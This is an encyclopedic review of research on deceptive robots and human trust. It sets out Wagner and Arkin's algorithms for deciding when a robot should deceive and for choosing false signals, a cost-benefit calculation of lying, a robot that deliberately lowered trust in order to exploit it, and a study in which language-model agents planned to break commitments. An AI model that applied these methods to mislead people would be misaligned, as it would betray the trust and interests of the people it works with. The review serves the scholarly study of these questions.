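# Robots that deceive people, and what deception does to human trust

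## What counts as robot deception, and how is trust in a robot measured?

Robot deception is the use of a robot to give someone a false impression of the world, the robot, or what the robot will do next. Researchers in human–robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots deal with one another, have built robots that hide, feint, cheat at games and lie, usually to find out how people respond. In *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), a person tries to guess which of two bottles a robot arm will take and to snatch it first. The arm deceives the person by reaching towards one bottle and then taking the other.

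### Definitions of deception

Scholars do not agree on what counts as deception, according to *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of 16 studies by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi. Bond and Robinson define it broadly as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively*, adopted this definition for their work on robots that hide from a pursuer, because it includes unconscious and unintended cases as well as deliberate ones. They call the sender the deceiver and the target the mark, and they read five steps into the definition: the deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, the mark receives it and interprets it, and the interpretation influences what the mark does. A false signal therefore works only if the mark can receive it, so colour camouflage does not work against a robot that sees in infrared.

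Other definitions are stricter. Wagner and Arkin cite McCleskey, who requires a deliberate action taken for a specific purpose, and Ettinger and Jehiel, who define deception as choosing actions to manipulate beliefs and exploit the resulting mistaken inferences. Such definitions assume a deceiver with aims and a target with beliefs, so they are awkward to apply when either one is a machine. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), this is partly why computer scientists broadened the psychologists' definition of deception, the fostering of false belief. The paper instead adopts a definition from the military strategists Bell and Whaley, "the distortion of perceived reality", which a deceiver can bring about by showing something false or hiding something true.

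The definitions classify some cases differently. A grasshopper coloured like rock and moss gives predators false information and lives longer as a result, so it counts as deceptive under Bond and Robinson's definition. It does not count under definitions that require intent, because the grasshopper has no plan and no beliefs about what a bird thinks. A lie told for gain counts under both. If a robot's battery gauge jams and the robot reports a low charge all day, definitions that require intent exclude the false report because nobody intended it. Bond and Robinson's definition also excludes most faults, but because a random fault does not tend to benefit anyone. If the jammed gauge regularly led staff to charge this robot ahead of the others, the fault would count as deception under a literal reading of their definition.

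Deceiving people for their own good is known in the literature as other-oriented deception. Esposito and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot did this by making a gesture of happy surprise at older adults' performance on a task even when they had given several wrong answers. Read strictly, Bond and Robinson's otherwise broader definition counts such a gesture only if the robot, or someone behind it, also gains. Dragan and colleagues define deceptive motion without reference to benefit, as motion that tricks an observer into believing that the robot is not heading for its actual goal.

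### Lies, misleading actions and errors

A lie is one kind of deception. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the word only for cases in which an automated agent communicates information that it knows to be false, and treats deception through behaviour separately. A machine can be said to "know" that its message is false if the message contradicts its stored model, and an engineer could in principle compare the two. In the case of the arm and the bottles, there is no message to compare. The person draws a false conclusion from a movement that really took place.

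Esposito and colleagues describe a robot that sometimes misreported its move in rock-paper-scissors and sometimes changed its hand gesture after seeing its opponent's. They class both as deception, but a player who sees the hand change may hold no false belief, so changing the gesture seems better described as "cheating".

The boundary of lying is also unclear. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* concedes that an explanation constructed after a decision could count as a lie, since the reasons it gives played no part in that decision. A very short explanation that leaves the listener's false beliefs uncorrected could count as a lie by omission.

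An error differs from either in that nothing about it serves to mislead, but a lie can closely follow an error. In an online simulation reported in Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?*, a robot in a virtual factory presented participants with ten boxes, three of them wrong. Each wrong box looked like a mistake to the participant. In one version of the study, the robot then said that it had picked the correct box and that something else must have gone wrong. Esterwood and Robert call this a denial and study it as a way of repairing trust, but the statement was false and shielded the robot from blame, so it is a lie under every definition above that a robot can satisfy. The experimenters had programmed all three mistakes to occur at the same points for every participant. Such staged errors are common in the research, where "error" usually means an event that participants take for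 one.

### Who deceives when a robot deceives

"The robot deceived her" can describe quite different arrangements. In the bottle game, people gave software the goal of misleading an observer, and the software planned the path by estimating which bottle the observer would expect. In other studies, a hidden person controls the robot. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had an experimenter in an adjacent room control a virtual robot that participants believed ran by itself. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, find deception in the design itself. They argue that a human face on a machine shows something false, and that a chatbot's "I think" hides the statistical calculation behind it. They count such features as deception whether or not the designer meant to mislead,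 which fits poorly with their own definition of deception as a deliberate act.

Esposito and colleagues conclude that a robot cannot technically deceive, but can be an instrument of deception for which its developers are responsible. They may be right about responsibility, but that does not settle whether a robot can be called a deceiver. Bond and Robinson's definition of deception does not require intention, so Wagner and Arkin can call a robot a deceiver without claiming that it has a mind, much as they do with the grasshopper.

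In studying trust, what a person believes caused a robot's deception matters at least as much as the actual cause. Of the twelve people who played the bottle game, two attributed the feint to a programmer who had drawn the movement by hand, and three to the mechanics of the arm. A person who blames the mechanics has learned nothing about the robot's honesty, but one who blames a programmer has a reason to distrust that programmer. *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents a model based on this second possibility. It includes the user, the robot and a deployer, the person or organisation whom the user holds responsible for the encounter, such as the researcher in a laboratory or the manager who brings a robot into a workplace. Under this model, a user's low rating of the robot may express mistrust of the deployer.

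### Trust, trustworthiness and their violation

HRI has no single accepted definition of trust. Kox and colleagues use a typical one, in which trust is a person's willingness, in an uncertain and risky situation, to be vulnerable and to act on an agent's decisions and advice, expecting that the agent will help to achieve a common goal. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities a person sees in the agent that lead them to trust it or not. Many studies follow a model from management research that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is concern for the other party beyond the agent's own interests, and integrity is honesty and steady adherence to principles that the other party accepts. A robot arm that feints well at bottles shows ability, but perhaps also gives people reason to doubt its integrity.

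A related scheme divides trust into performance trust, which is confidence that a robot is able and reliable, and moral trust, which is confidence that it is honest and well-meaning. Ability belongs roughly under performance trust, and benevolence and integrity under moral trust. Breaches of trust divide in the same way. A breach is a competence violation if people attribute it to a lack of ability, and an integrity violation if they attribute it to dishonesty. The same event can therefore be either, depending on what people believe caused it.

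Kox and colleagues tested something close to this with 44 students in a military computer game. A virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, led each student through an area with hidden explosives, and one went off a few metres ahead. Before the blast, students' mean ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity were all near 4 on a five-point scale. Just after it, ability was at 2.4 and the other two were at 3 or slightly above. Benevolence then rose to 3.8 if the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the device, but fell to 2.7 if it said it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Whether the partner was human or robotic made no difference. The partner did not lie in either version, so the second is strictly a breach of benevolence, not integrity, and a simple division between competence and integrity does not cover such cases.

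Moral and performance violations are hard to compare fairly because a lie often harms its victim more than a blunder does. Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, proposed a search-and-rescue task in which both kinds of failure would be equally large, so that any difference in trust would come from the kind of failure. Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2022), in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, planned to repeat the comparison in a realistic simulation as well as on a flat grid. An online experiment, *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), later found that moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance violations did.

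This whole vocabulary is open to objection. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) draw on sociology and philosophy to separate trust from reliance. People rely on a tool because of certain facts about it, and they are disappointed if it breaks. Trust exposes them to betrayal, which requires self-interest and an intention to harm, and a robot has neither. Strictly, then, a robot could never commit an integrity violation. Wacquez and colleagues do not go that far. They accept that people apply moral expectations to robots anyway and can react to a breach much as they would to a person's, and the experiments measure that reaction.

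### Ratings and behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust in a robot with a questionnaire. In the bottle game, people rated the robot's trustworthiness on a single seven-point scale before and after the feint. A single rating can show that trust fell, but not whether people doubted the robot's ability, benevolence or integrity. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) measures several kinds of trust separately. Malle and Ullman (2023) describe its development in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*. They asked people to place each of 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness between trust in an agent's capacity and trust in its character. They had expected the ratings to fall into two groups but found four. The first version of the scale has 16 items, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024).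 The reliable subscale includes "predictable" and "consistent", the capable subscale "skilled" and "competent", the sincere subscale "genuine" and "candid", and the ethical subscale "principled" and "has integrity". The first two subscales measure performance trust, and the last two measure moral trust. A second version adds benevolence and has 20 items.

Respondents can mark any item "Does Not Fit" if it makes no sense for the robot, and they do so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. An average moral-trust score therefore describes only the respondents who thought the question made sense. Malle and Ullman also report that the subscales often correlate above .50 and that statistical analysis typically finds just two factors, performance and moral, so a person's general impression of a robot may influence every answer. In favour of the finer divisions, they cite an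 experiment in which information about an agent's kindness changed benevolence scores more than scores on the other subscales.

*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises a different doubt, that the MDMT may not work in real encounters with robots. Researchers validated the scale by having people read a sentence about a robot's behaviour, rate the robot, and rate it again after new information.

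On an older checklist for trust in automation, people rate whether the agent is deceptive, and agreeing that it is lowers the trust score (Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert, *Old Wine in New Bottles*). In an experiment on deception, a lower score on that checklist may partly reflect that people noticed the deception.

Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. In one study that Esposito and colleagues review, a robot gave wrong suggestions during a memory card game, and the researchers recorded whether players took its advice. In another, 14 adults played a trust game, in which a player hands over tokens in the hope that the partner will return a share, and the researchers counted the tokens handed over. Eight of the 16 reviewed studies measured trust, and no two used the same named questionnaire or the same task. Esposito and colleagues judged the outcomes of the 16 studies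 too varied to pool statistically.

*Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) treats questionnaires and behavioural tasks as the two main ways of measuring trust. There are good reasons to expect their results to differ. A player who doesn't know where a card is may follow a robot she thinks is dishonest, because any hint is better than a guess, so she relies on the robot without trusting it much. Another may rate a robot highly but ignore it because she remembers the card herself. The setting also affects trust. Cameron and colleagues point out that volunteers in a university laboratory are assured that they won't be harmed, which may raise their trust in the robot above the level it would reach in a workplace. They also mention an experiment in which a robot's apology made people more inclined to use it but lowered their opinion of its capability. People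 reported both in answer to questions, so even two self-reports from the same people can differ.

What a study can show depends a good deal on its design. A live game with a physical robot shows how people react when they are tricked, but such games tend to be small, like the one with twelve players and two bottles. In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden operator lets experimenters give a robot abilities it does not yet have. The results show how people react to a robot they believe is autonomous, but not what autonomous robots would do. Online videos reach far more people and show everyone the same behaviour, but participants only watch. An interactive simulation such as the box-sorting factory gives them a task, though little is at stake. Written scenarios are the cheapest and easiest to control, since a researcher can change one sentence and leave the rest alone. They measure how people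 judge a robot they have only read about, which may differ from how they would treat one that had just misled them.

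## When does interdependence theory say a robot should deceive?

Interdependence theory is a theory in social psychology about how people behave when what each gains or loses depends on the other. Wagner and Arkin used it to work out when a robot should deceive. They concluded that a robot would benefit from deceiving when its results depend heavily on what the other party does and the two parties' interests conflict. They leave whether it would be right to deceive to public and professional debate.

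### Outcome matrices

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out interdependence theory in a 1978 book. They held that people adjust their behaviour to the pattern of rewards and costs they see in a situation. An outcome is a reward minus a cost, and an outcome matrix is a table of each party's outcome for every pair of actions they might choose.

*Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction* (Wagner and Arkin, 2008) uses a toxic spill as an example. An autonomous robot and a person steering another robot each choose whether to rescue a victim or clean up a hazard. When there are five hazards and two victims and the jobs are independent, the autonomous robot scores 5 for cleaning up and 1 for rescuing, whatever the person does. If the victims need cleaning before anyone can move them, the robot gets those scores only when the person chooses the same job, and otherwise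 gets nothing. It then cannot choose well without predicting what the person will do.

Game theory uses the same tables, but according to Wagner and Arkin (2011), it assumes that players try to maximise their outcomes, know everyone's payoffs, and face payoffs that stay fixed throughout the game. Interdependence theory drops these assumptions. It allows for people who mentally replace the table they face with one that reflects their character, as when an altruist treats the partner's outcomes as her own. The work on deception makes little use of this, since the mark picks the action that seems best for itself, much as a player in game theory would.

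### Measuring dependence and conflict

The theory describes a two-person situation along four dimensions, two of which matter for deception. Interdependence is how much one party's outcomes depend on what the other does. Correspondence is how much the two parties' outcomes rise and fall together.

To calculate them for a situation with two actions each, one splits each party's outcomes into three effects. BC is the average change in a party's outcome when that party switches action. PC is the average change when the partner switches. JC is the part that depends on the particular combination of actions. The robot's interdependence is

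α = (PC² + JC²) / (BC² + PC² + JC²)

α, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the robot's outcomes that the robot cannot determine by its own choice alone. In the toxic spill example, α is 0 when the jobs are independent and about 0.76 when they are linked.

Correspondence combines the effects for both parties. With 1 for the robot and 2 for its partner,

β = 2(BC₁·PC₂ + PC₁·BC₂ + JC₁·JC₂) / (BC₁² + PC₁² + JC₁² + BC₂² + PC₂² + JC₂²)

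β runs from −1, where one party gains whatever the other loses, to +1, where they gain and lose together. If the two parties' outcomes vary by the same amount, β is the ordinary correlation coefficient between those outcomes across the four cells of the matrix.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the calculation works. In Wagner and Arkin's version, each party gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 12. Switching to cooperation lowers the robot's average outcome from 8 to 4, so BC is −4. If the partner switches to cooperation, the robot's average rises from 2 to 10, so PC is 8. The robot loses 4 by cooperating whatever the partner does, so JC is 0. This gives α = 64/80 = 0.8, which means each party depends heavily on the other. The partner's figures are identical, so β = 2(−32 − 32)/160 = −0.8, which means the parties'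 interests mostly conflict.

There is some evidence that a robot can use these coordinates to choose well. Wagner and Arkin simulated the toxic spill, running 30 trials in each condition. When the jobs were linked, a robot that used the coordinates did better than one that always pursued its own highest score, but the two did equally well when the jobs were independent.

### The two conditions

Wagner and Arkin derive their conditions from Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, under which the message is false and tends to benefit the deceiver. They argue that if the robot's and the mark's outcomes corresponded, a true message could be expected to benefit both, so a robot that does better by sending a false one must be in conflict with the mark. The robot must also depend on the mark, because the benefit has to come through what the mark does.

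The running example is a robot at a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot can leave honest tracks to its hiding place, which helps the soldiers looking for it, or false tracks that lead elsewhere, which helps the robot and hurts the soldiers. In a version with two hiding places, the robot scores 10 if the searcher looks in the wrong one and −10 if it is found, while the searcher's scores are the reverse. The formulas then give α = 1 and β = −1, the strongest case for deception that the theory allows.

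The algorithm for deciding when to deceive has three steps:

1. The robot fills in the outcome matrix it expects, using its model of itself and its partner model, which is its stored picture of the other party's features, possible actions and preferences.
2. It calculates α and β from the matrix.
3. It concludes that the situation warrants deception if α is greater than a threshold k₁ and β is less than a threshold k₂.

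The thresholds are constants that depend on the application. The method also assumes that the robot can build an accurate matrix, which is a large part of the difficulty in most dealings with people. A robot that overestimates how far a person's interests conflict with its own will conclude that deception is warranted when it isn't.

Wagner and Arkin call the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, because the robot must also have a false signal that will reach the mark and change the mark's choice in the robot's favour. For example, a robot that leaves no tracks cannot lay a false trail, even if it would gain from one. A separate algorithm chooses among the available signals.

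Caution is a sensible alternative to deception when there is dependence and conflict. In their earlier work on random matrices, Wagner and Arkin recommended that a robot in this kind of situation choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Where α was at least 0.75 and β was 0 or below, a robot following this rule averaged 14.79, against 14.27 for one that pursued its highest outcome, though the margins of error overlap.

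### Five test situations

Wagner and Arkin applied the algorithm to five standard situations to check whether its results matched common sense. Each cell below gives the robot's outcome, then its partner's. In chicken, "cooperate" means taking the safe action.

| Situation | Both cooperate | Only robot cooperates | Only partner cooperates | Neither cooperates | α | β | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
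| Cooperative | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 6, 6 | 0, 12 | 12, 0 | 6, 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 12, 12 | 0, 8 | 8, 0 | 4, 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8, 8 | 0, 12 | 12, 0 | 4, 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8, 8 | 4, 12 | 12, 4 | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

The theory's answers mostly match everyday expectations. Teammates are in a cooperative situation and rarely deceive each other, while poker players are in a competitive one and do so constantly. Lending a friend money is a trust situation, in which both people do best if both cooperate, but neither should cooperate if the other won't. Wagner and Arkin give military and police work as examples of the prisoner's dilemma, and negotiating the price of a house as an example of chicken, because each side can settle for a middling result or hold out and risk losing the deal.

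The coordinates in the table follow from the formulas, but they do not support all the verdicts. When Wagner and Arkin first published the algorithm in 2009, they set k₁ at 0.66 and k₂ at −0.33. The competitive situation has an α of only 0.5, so the algorithm should have rejected it, yet they marked it as warranting deception. Rejecting it would have been awkward, since it is the purest conflict of the five. In a later manuscript they lowered k₁ to 0.49, which makes the algorithm accept the competitive situation and changes none of the other results. They still explain the verdict on the cooperative situation partly by saying that its α is below 0.49, when it is 0.5. That verdict is correct, however, because a β of 1.0 rules out deception whatever the value of α.

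No choice of thresholds can separate chicken from the trust situation, because the two have the same coordinates, but Wagner and Arkin answer "no" for trust and "yes or no" for chicken. In the trust situation JC is +4 for each party, because both gain when their actions match. In chicken it is −4, because both gain when their actions differ. The formula for β hides this difference because it multiplies the two parties' figures, and −4 times −4 is the same as 4 times 4. The difference matters for deception because the robot's best result in the trust situation is also its partner's best, whereas in chicken the robot gets its best result, 12, only if the partner gets 4.

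Wagner and Arkin say that chicken will warrant deception if the risky action has a much higher payoff than the safe one. That is true in principle, but the payoff has to be very large. If the payoff for being the only one to take the risk rises from 12 to 20 and nothing else changes, β falls from 0.2 to about −0.14. It does not fall below −0.33 until that payoff reaches about 135.

The measure of conflict also depends on the units used for each party's outcomes. Multiplying all the partner's outcomes in the competitive situation by ten raises β from −1 to about −0.2, so the algorithm no longer recommends deception, even though each party still gains exactly when the other loses. A designer who scores the robot's outcomes in points and the person's in pounds could therefore change the recommendation without changing the situation. If the units are the same, the algorithm fails to detect conflicts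 in which one side has far more at stake than the other.

### The simulation

Wagner and Arkin next tested how much a robot would gain by recognising these situations. They generated 1,000 random outcome matrices, in which two simulated agents each had two unnamed actions. In the control condition, both agents chose the action that maximised their own outcome. In the other two conditions, the deceiver first ran the algorithm. If it recommended deception, the deceiver showed the mark a false matrix, called the induced matrix, and used the true one to choose its own action. The mark acted on the induced matrix every time in one condition and 80% of the time in the other.

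The algorithm recommended deception in 191 of the 1,000 situations. The deceiver's average outcome was significantly higher with perfect deception than with none, as it was when deception succeeded 80% of the time. Wagner and Arkin take this as evidence that a robot that can recognise when to deceive will do its job better.

This result follows largely from the set-up. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two agents that each pursue their own outcome both refuse to cooperate and get 4 each. If one convinces the other that cooperating gives a better outcome, the deceiver gets 12 and the mark gets 0. With an 80% chance of success, the deceiver still expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4. A failed attempt leaves the deceiver no worse off, because the mark then does what it would have done anyway. For the same reason, 80% success should give about four fifths of the gain from perfect deception in any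 set of matrices. All of the gain comes from the 191 situations, because in all others the agents behave as they do in the control condition.

The simulation did not include a deceiver that lied in all 1,000 situations, or one that lied in 191 chosen at random, so it cannot show that the thresholds pick out the right occasions. An agent that can change the mark's choice without penalty loses nothing by trying in every situation, including those the algorithm rejects. The simulation does show that effective deception without penalty is better for the deceiver than no deception.

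The 19.1% figure comes from random numbers, and situations in a hospital or a warehouse are not random, so it doesn't measure how often a robot would gain by deceiving in real dealings. The later manuscript reports this figure with k₁ at 0.49, and the 2009 work reported exactly the same figure with k₁ at 0.66. A lower threshold should admit more situations, so Wagner and Arkin probably changed the threshold in the text without rerunning the simulation.

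### The cost of being caught

In the simulation, the mark never discovers the deception or meets the deceiver again. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which models deception between agents that reason about each other's thinking, describes a type of deception that typically relies on a similar assumption, that the victim does not adapt. The deceiver must be able to study the victim's responses for long enough to exploit them without, for example, irritating the victim into behaving differently. In *Robots that Need to Mislead*, Arkin accepts that anything beyond "simple one-shot deception scenarios" needs considerable further study, and that a robot would need a far more sophisticated model of the mark to keep a deception going.

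A simple calculation shows how much repeated dealings could matter. Suppose that a robot is considering a single lie to someone it will go on working with. Let p be the chance of being caught and g the gain if it is not. If the person catches the lie, the robot gains nothing and loses c in every later round, because the person no longer cooperates as fully. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round counts compared with the present one. The later losses then add up to c(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals cδ/(1−δ). The lie pays only if

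(1−p)g > p·c·δ/(1−δ)

With the invented values p = 0.25, g = 10, c = 5 and δ = 0.9, the expected gain from lying is 7.5 and the expected loss is 11.25, so the robot should tell the truth, even though it would get away with the lie three times out of four. If the two will never meet again, δ is 0 and so is the expected loss, so lying is the better choice unless the robot is certain to be caught. With the other values unchanged, honesty becomes the better choice once δ passes about 0.86.

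Neither α nor β includes any of the quantities in this calculation. Two situations can have the same outcome matrix, and so get the same answer from the algorithm, even if one is a chance encounter and the other is one day in a care robot's years with a patient. The calculation also assumes that the person never forgives the lie. If the loss of cooperation lasts only three rounds, the expected loss falls to about 3 and lying is again the better policy. With these numbers, the distrust has to last at least eleven rounds for honesty to be better. So even on a purely selfish calculation, whether a robot should deceive depends partly on how people react to being deceived and how long the reaction lasts, which only experiments with people can measure.

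*Lies and Deception* (Wagner, 2016) took a step towards including the penalty for being caught. A small humanoid robot, NAO, looked at a playing card, a person guessed its colour, and the robot announced whether the guess was right. The person could challenge the announcement. In the test, the person knew the colour and always guessed correctly, so the robot lost 10 points whenever it told the truth and gained 10 for an unchallenged lie. Wagner's reported totals fit a loss of 30 points for a challenged lie. With those payoffs, lying is the better choice only if the chance of a challenge is below one half.

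The robot played six rounds with each of four people. Those in orange uniforms had an 80% chance of challenging it and those in green a 20% chance. In one version, the robot learned how often each person challenged it and used uniform colour to predict what new players would do. It lied in 25% of rounds with the likely challengers and 92% with the unlikely ones, and finished with −160 points. When it learned about each person separately, without generalising from the uniforms, it lied to the likely challengers half the time and finished with −220. A robot that assumed everyone had a 50% chance of challenging it lied every time and finished with −240.

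The experiment shows that a robot can learn to lie less to people who are likely to catch it. It does not show how people respond to a lying robot, because Wagner scheduled the challenges in advance. The robot lost points when a player caught it in a lie, but the player was no more suspicious in the next round.

Other researchers have modelled longer relationships. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) treats deception as a game over several stages, in which the other robots are also rational and may deceive in return. It defines a "Price of Deception" for assessing designs. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) studies how to deceive people repeatedly, using a simulated mobile robot that varies its misleading paths from one encounter to the next.

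A robot that models human trust may still choose to damage it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulated a robot that planned around a person's trust, on the assumption that a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot suggests. The robot sometimes lowered the person's trust on purpose to exploit this. In the calculation above, c had become negative because the robot profited from distrust, so being caught did not deter it. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for gaining trust.

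### False messages without conflict

Parties with shared interests can sometimes do better with deception than with the truth, contrary to what the argument for the conflict condition assumes. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) describes a model in which a person and a robot move a table together. The robot begins by pulling the table away from the goal. This misleads the person into thinking that the robot has no interest in reaching it, so the person does more of the work. Both do better than under the alternative strategies. The robot's behavior is deception on Bond and Robinson's definition because it gives a false impression and benefits from it.

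A simpler version of Wagner's card game, without challenges, is another example. The robot and the person both scored points if the person believed the guess was right, so their outcomes corresponded perfectly, yet the robot lied every time the guess was wrong. Wagner describes polite lies as also benefiting both sides, and white lies as helping the listener while making little or no difference to the liar. He keeps the link between deception and conflict only by narrowing the definition, so that a deceptive lie must benefit the liar at the listener's expense. Bond and Robinson's definition, from which the 2009 algorithm starts, does not include harm to the mark.

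The algorithm also does not account for other-oriented deception or playful tricks. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) describes a robot that imitates street vendors who entertain customers by repeatedly snatching an ice cream cone away before handing it over.

Wagner and Arkin suggest that a rescue robot might need to deceive a panicking victim to gain the victim's cooperation. They treat this helpful deception as one of the rare cases in which a helper's goals conflict with those of the person it is helping. Whether the algorithm would recommend deception here depends on what the designer enters in the matrix. If the victim's outcomes stand for what the victim wants at that moment, which may be to run, there is a conflict and the robot may deceive. If they stand for the victim's survival, the robot and the victim want the same thing and the algorithm recommends against deception. The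 theory does not specify which of these the matrix should record, although Kelley and Thibaut's approach allows either.

### Evidence from human and artificial behaviour

Wagner and Arkin hoped that their conditions would also describe when people deceive each other. Their evidence was the comparison with the five situations, for which they themselves judged what people would normally do. They call this preliminary support and say that psychological experiments are needed to find out whether people would pick the same situations as the algorithm. The simulation could not test this because no person took part in it. The first version of Wagner's card game could not test it either, because a coin toss determined the person's guesses and the robot chose its announcements according to its payoffs. The robot lied exactly when the theory predicted, but this shows only that the program worked as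 designed.

Research on language models offers some indirect evidence that the structure of a situation affects how often agents deceive. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of software agents running on three models made commitments to one another in six repeated games, then kept or broke them. Depending on the game, each model broke its commitments anywhere from almost never to almost always. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all of its commitments in 1,000 trials of Weakest Link but broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Agents planned most of the breaches in advance, describing them in their private plans.

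In a weakest-link game, everyone's result depends on whoever contributes least, so it resembles a trust situation with more players. In a volunteer's dilemma, somebody has to make a sacrifice that benefits everyone, and each player would prefer that someone else make it, so it resembles chicken. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore fit Wagner and Arkin's intuition that chicken invites more deception than trust does, and count against a measure that gives the two situations the same coordinates. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) proposes a related measure that might do better. It calculates the correlation between agents' outcomes over simulated play, so outcomes the agents are likely to reach count for more than those they would avoid. An ordinary correlation that weighted all four cells equally would still give 0.2 for both trust and chicken.

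## How did a robot choose false signals in the hide-and-seek experiments?

After a robot judges that a situation warrants deception, it still has to choose a false signal that will fool the particular mark. Wagner and Arkin's second algorithm, published in 2011, makes this choice. They tested it in games of hide-and-seek between robots, expecting the deceiver to succeed more often when it knew more about the mark.

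### From the true matrix to a false trail

The hider starts with the true matrix, which holds the outcomes both sides would really get. Only the hider knows where it is going to hide, so only the hider knows which search would pay off. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. The hider finds the search that would hurt it most, which is a search of its actual hiding place.
2. It builds the induced matrix, the one it wants the mark to believe in. To do so it subtracts a constant from the mark's outcome for that search and adds a constant to the mark's outcomes for all the others.
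3. For each false signal it could send, it predicts how the signal would change the mark's beliefs and what matrix the mark would then have in mind.
4. It picks the signal whose predicted matrix comes closest to the desired one.
5. It sends the signal and chooses its own action from the true matrix. The mark then acts on whatever it has come to believe.

Suppose there are two corridors and the hider has chosen the left one. The seeker would get 10 for searching left and −10 for searching right. With both constants set at 20, searching left becomes worth −10 and searching right becomes worth 10, so a seeker that believed the induced matrix would go right. Smaller constants would also work, as long as they add up to more than 20. Wagner and Arkin point out that the available signals limit how large the constants can usefully be, because a trail can at most make the seeker certain that the hider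 is in a particular corridor.

With three corridors, no trail can make the seeker expect exactly the payoffs in the induced matrix. If the hider is on the left, that matrix gives the seeker −10 for searching left and 10 for searching either of the other corridors. But the hider can be in only one place, so muddy tracks leading to the centre make the right-hand corridor look empty too. The hider therefore has to choose the trail that comes closest to producing the induced matrix.

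Wagner and Arkin first measured how close two matrices were by the ordinary geometric distance between them. This gave every cell the same weight, although a difference matters only if it changes where the seeker looks. They therefore averaged the seeker's outcomes for each search across the possible hiding places, and compared the averages. Their written steps don't quite match their description. The steps store any signal whose matrix is approximately equal to the desired one, so a later signal that passes would replace an earlier one even if the earlier one fitted better.

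### Predicting what the mark will believe

Step 3 is the hardest, and Wagner and Arkin suggest that this is also true of deception between people. They also suggest that it can lead to an endless regress, in which the hider knows that the trail is fake, the seeker knows that the hider knows, and so on. They stopped the regress at the first level by having their hider assume that the seeker will believe any clue it detects.

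The hider makes its prediction with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The cause is the hider's location, and the effects are a heat signature, a sound and a set of tracks, each of which can appear on the left, in the centre or on the right. The hider reasons backwards from these clues to work out the probability that the seeker should assign to each corridor. In the published example, all three clues point right, and the network gives a probability of 0.931 for the right corridor and 0.0345 for each of the other two.

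Wagner and Arkin do not print the probabilities used in this example, but the result follows if the three corridors start out equally likely and each clue is three times as likely to point right when the hider is on the right as when it is elsewhere. Three clues then favour the right corridor over each alternative by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, which gives it a probability of 27/29, or 0.931. On the same assumption, one clue gives 0.6 and two give about 0.82. A seeker that always searches the most likely corridor would therefore follow even a single clue.

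The hider then multiplies the seeker's outcomes by these probabilities. For a seeker that believes the clues, searching right has an expected value of 10 × 0.931 − 10 × 0.069, or about 8.6, while searching left or centre has an expected value of about −9.3 each. The signal should therefore make the seeker search right and miss a hider that is on the left or in the centre.

### What did the simulation show about knowing the mark?

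Wagner and Arkin tested the algorithm in MissionLab, a program for designing and simulating robot missions. The hider chose one of three corridors at random, and the seeker could search only one. A seeker could have any, all or none of three sensors: infrared to detect heat signatures, hearing to detect sounds, and vision to detect tracks. The tests included all eight possible types of seeker.

Before sending its signal, the hider could ask the seeker between zero and three questions, one about each sensor, in random order. The seeker always answered truthfully. The questions stood in for what a more capable robot might observe for itself, such as the seeker carrying a camera.

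The hider escaped in 78% of games when it asked nothing and in 95% when it asked all three questions. Seekers with no sensors missed it about 66% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three corridors. Seekers with one sensor missed it significantly more often, but their results did not differ significantly from those of seekers with two.

A rough calculation explains most of these results. Assume the hider uses one kind of signal, the signal fools every seeker that can detect it, and all other seekers choose at random. A hider that knows nothing about the seeker has an even chance of picking a signal the seeker can detect, so it should escape ½ + ½ × ⅔, or 83% of the time. A fully informed hider fools every seeker except the one type in eight that has no sensors, so it should escape 96% of the time. The reported figures are close to both. The third question doesn't help under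 these assumptions, because a hider that knows the seeker lacks two of the sensors will try the third kind of signal whatever the answer.

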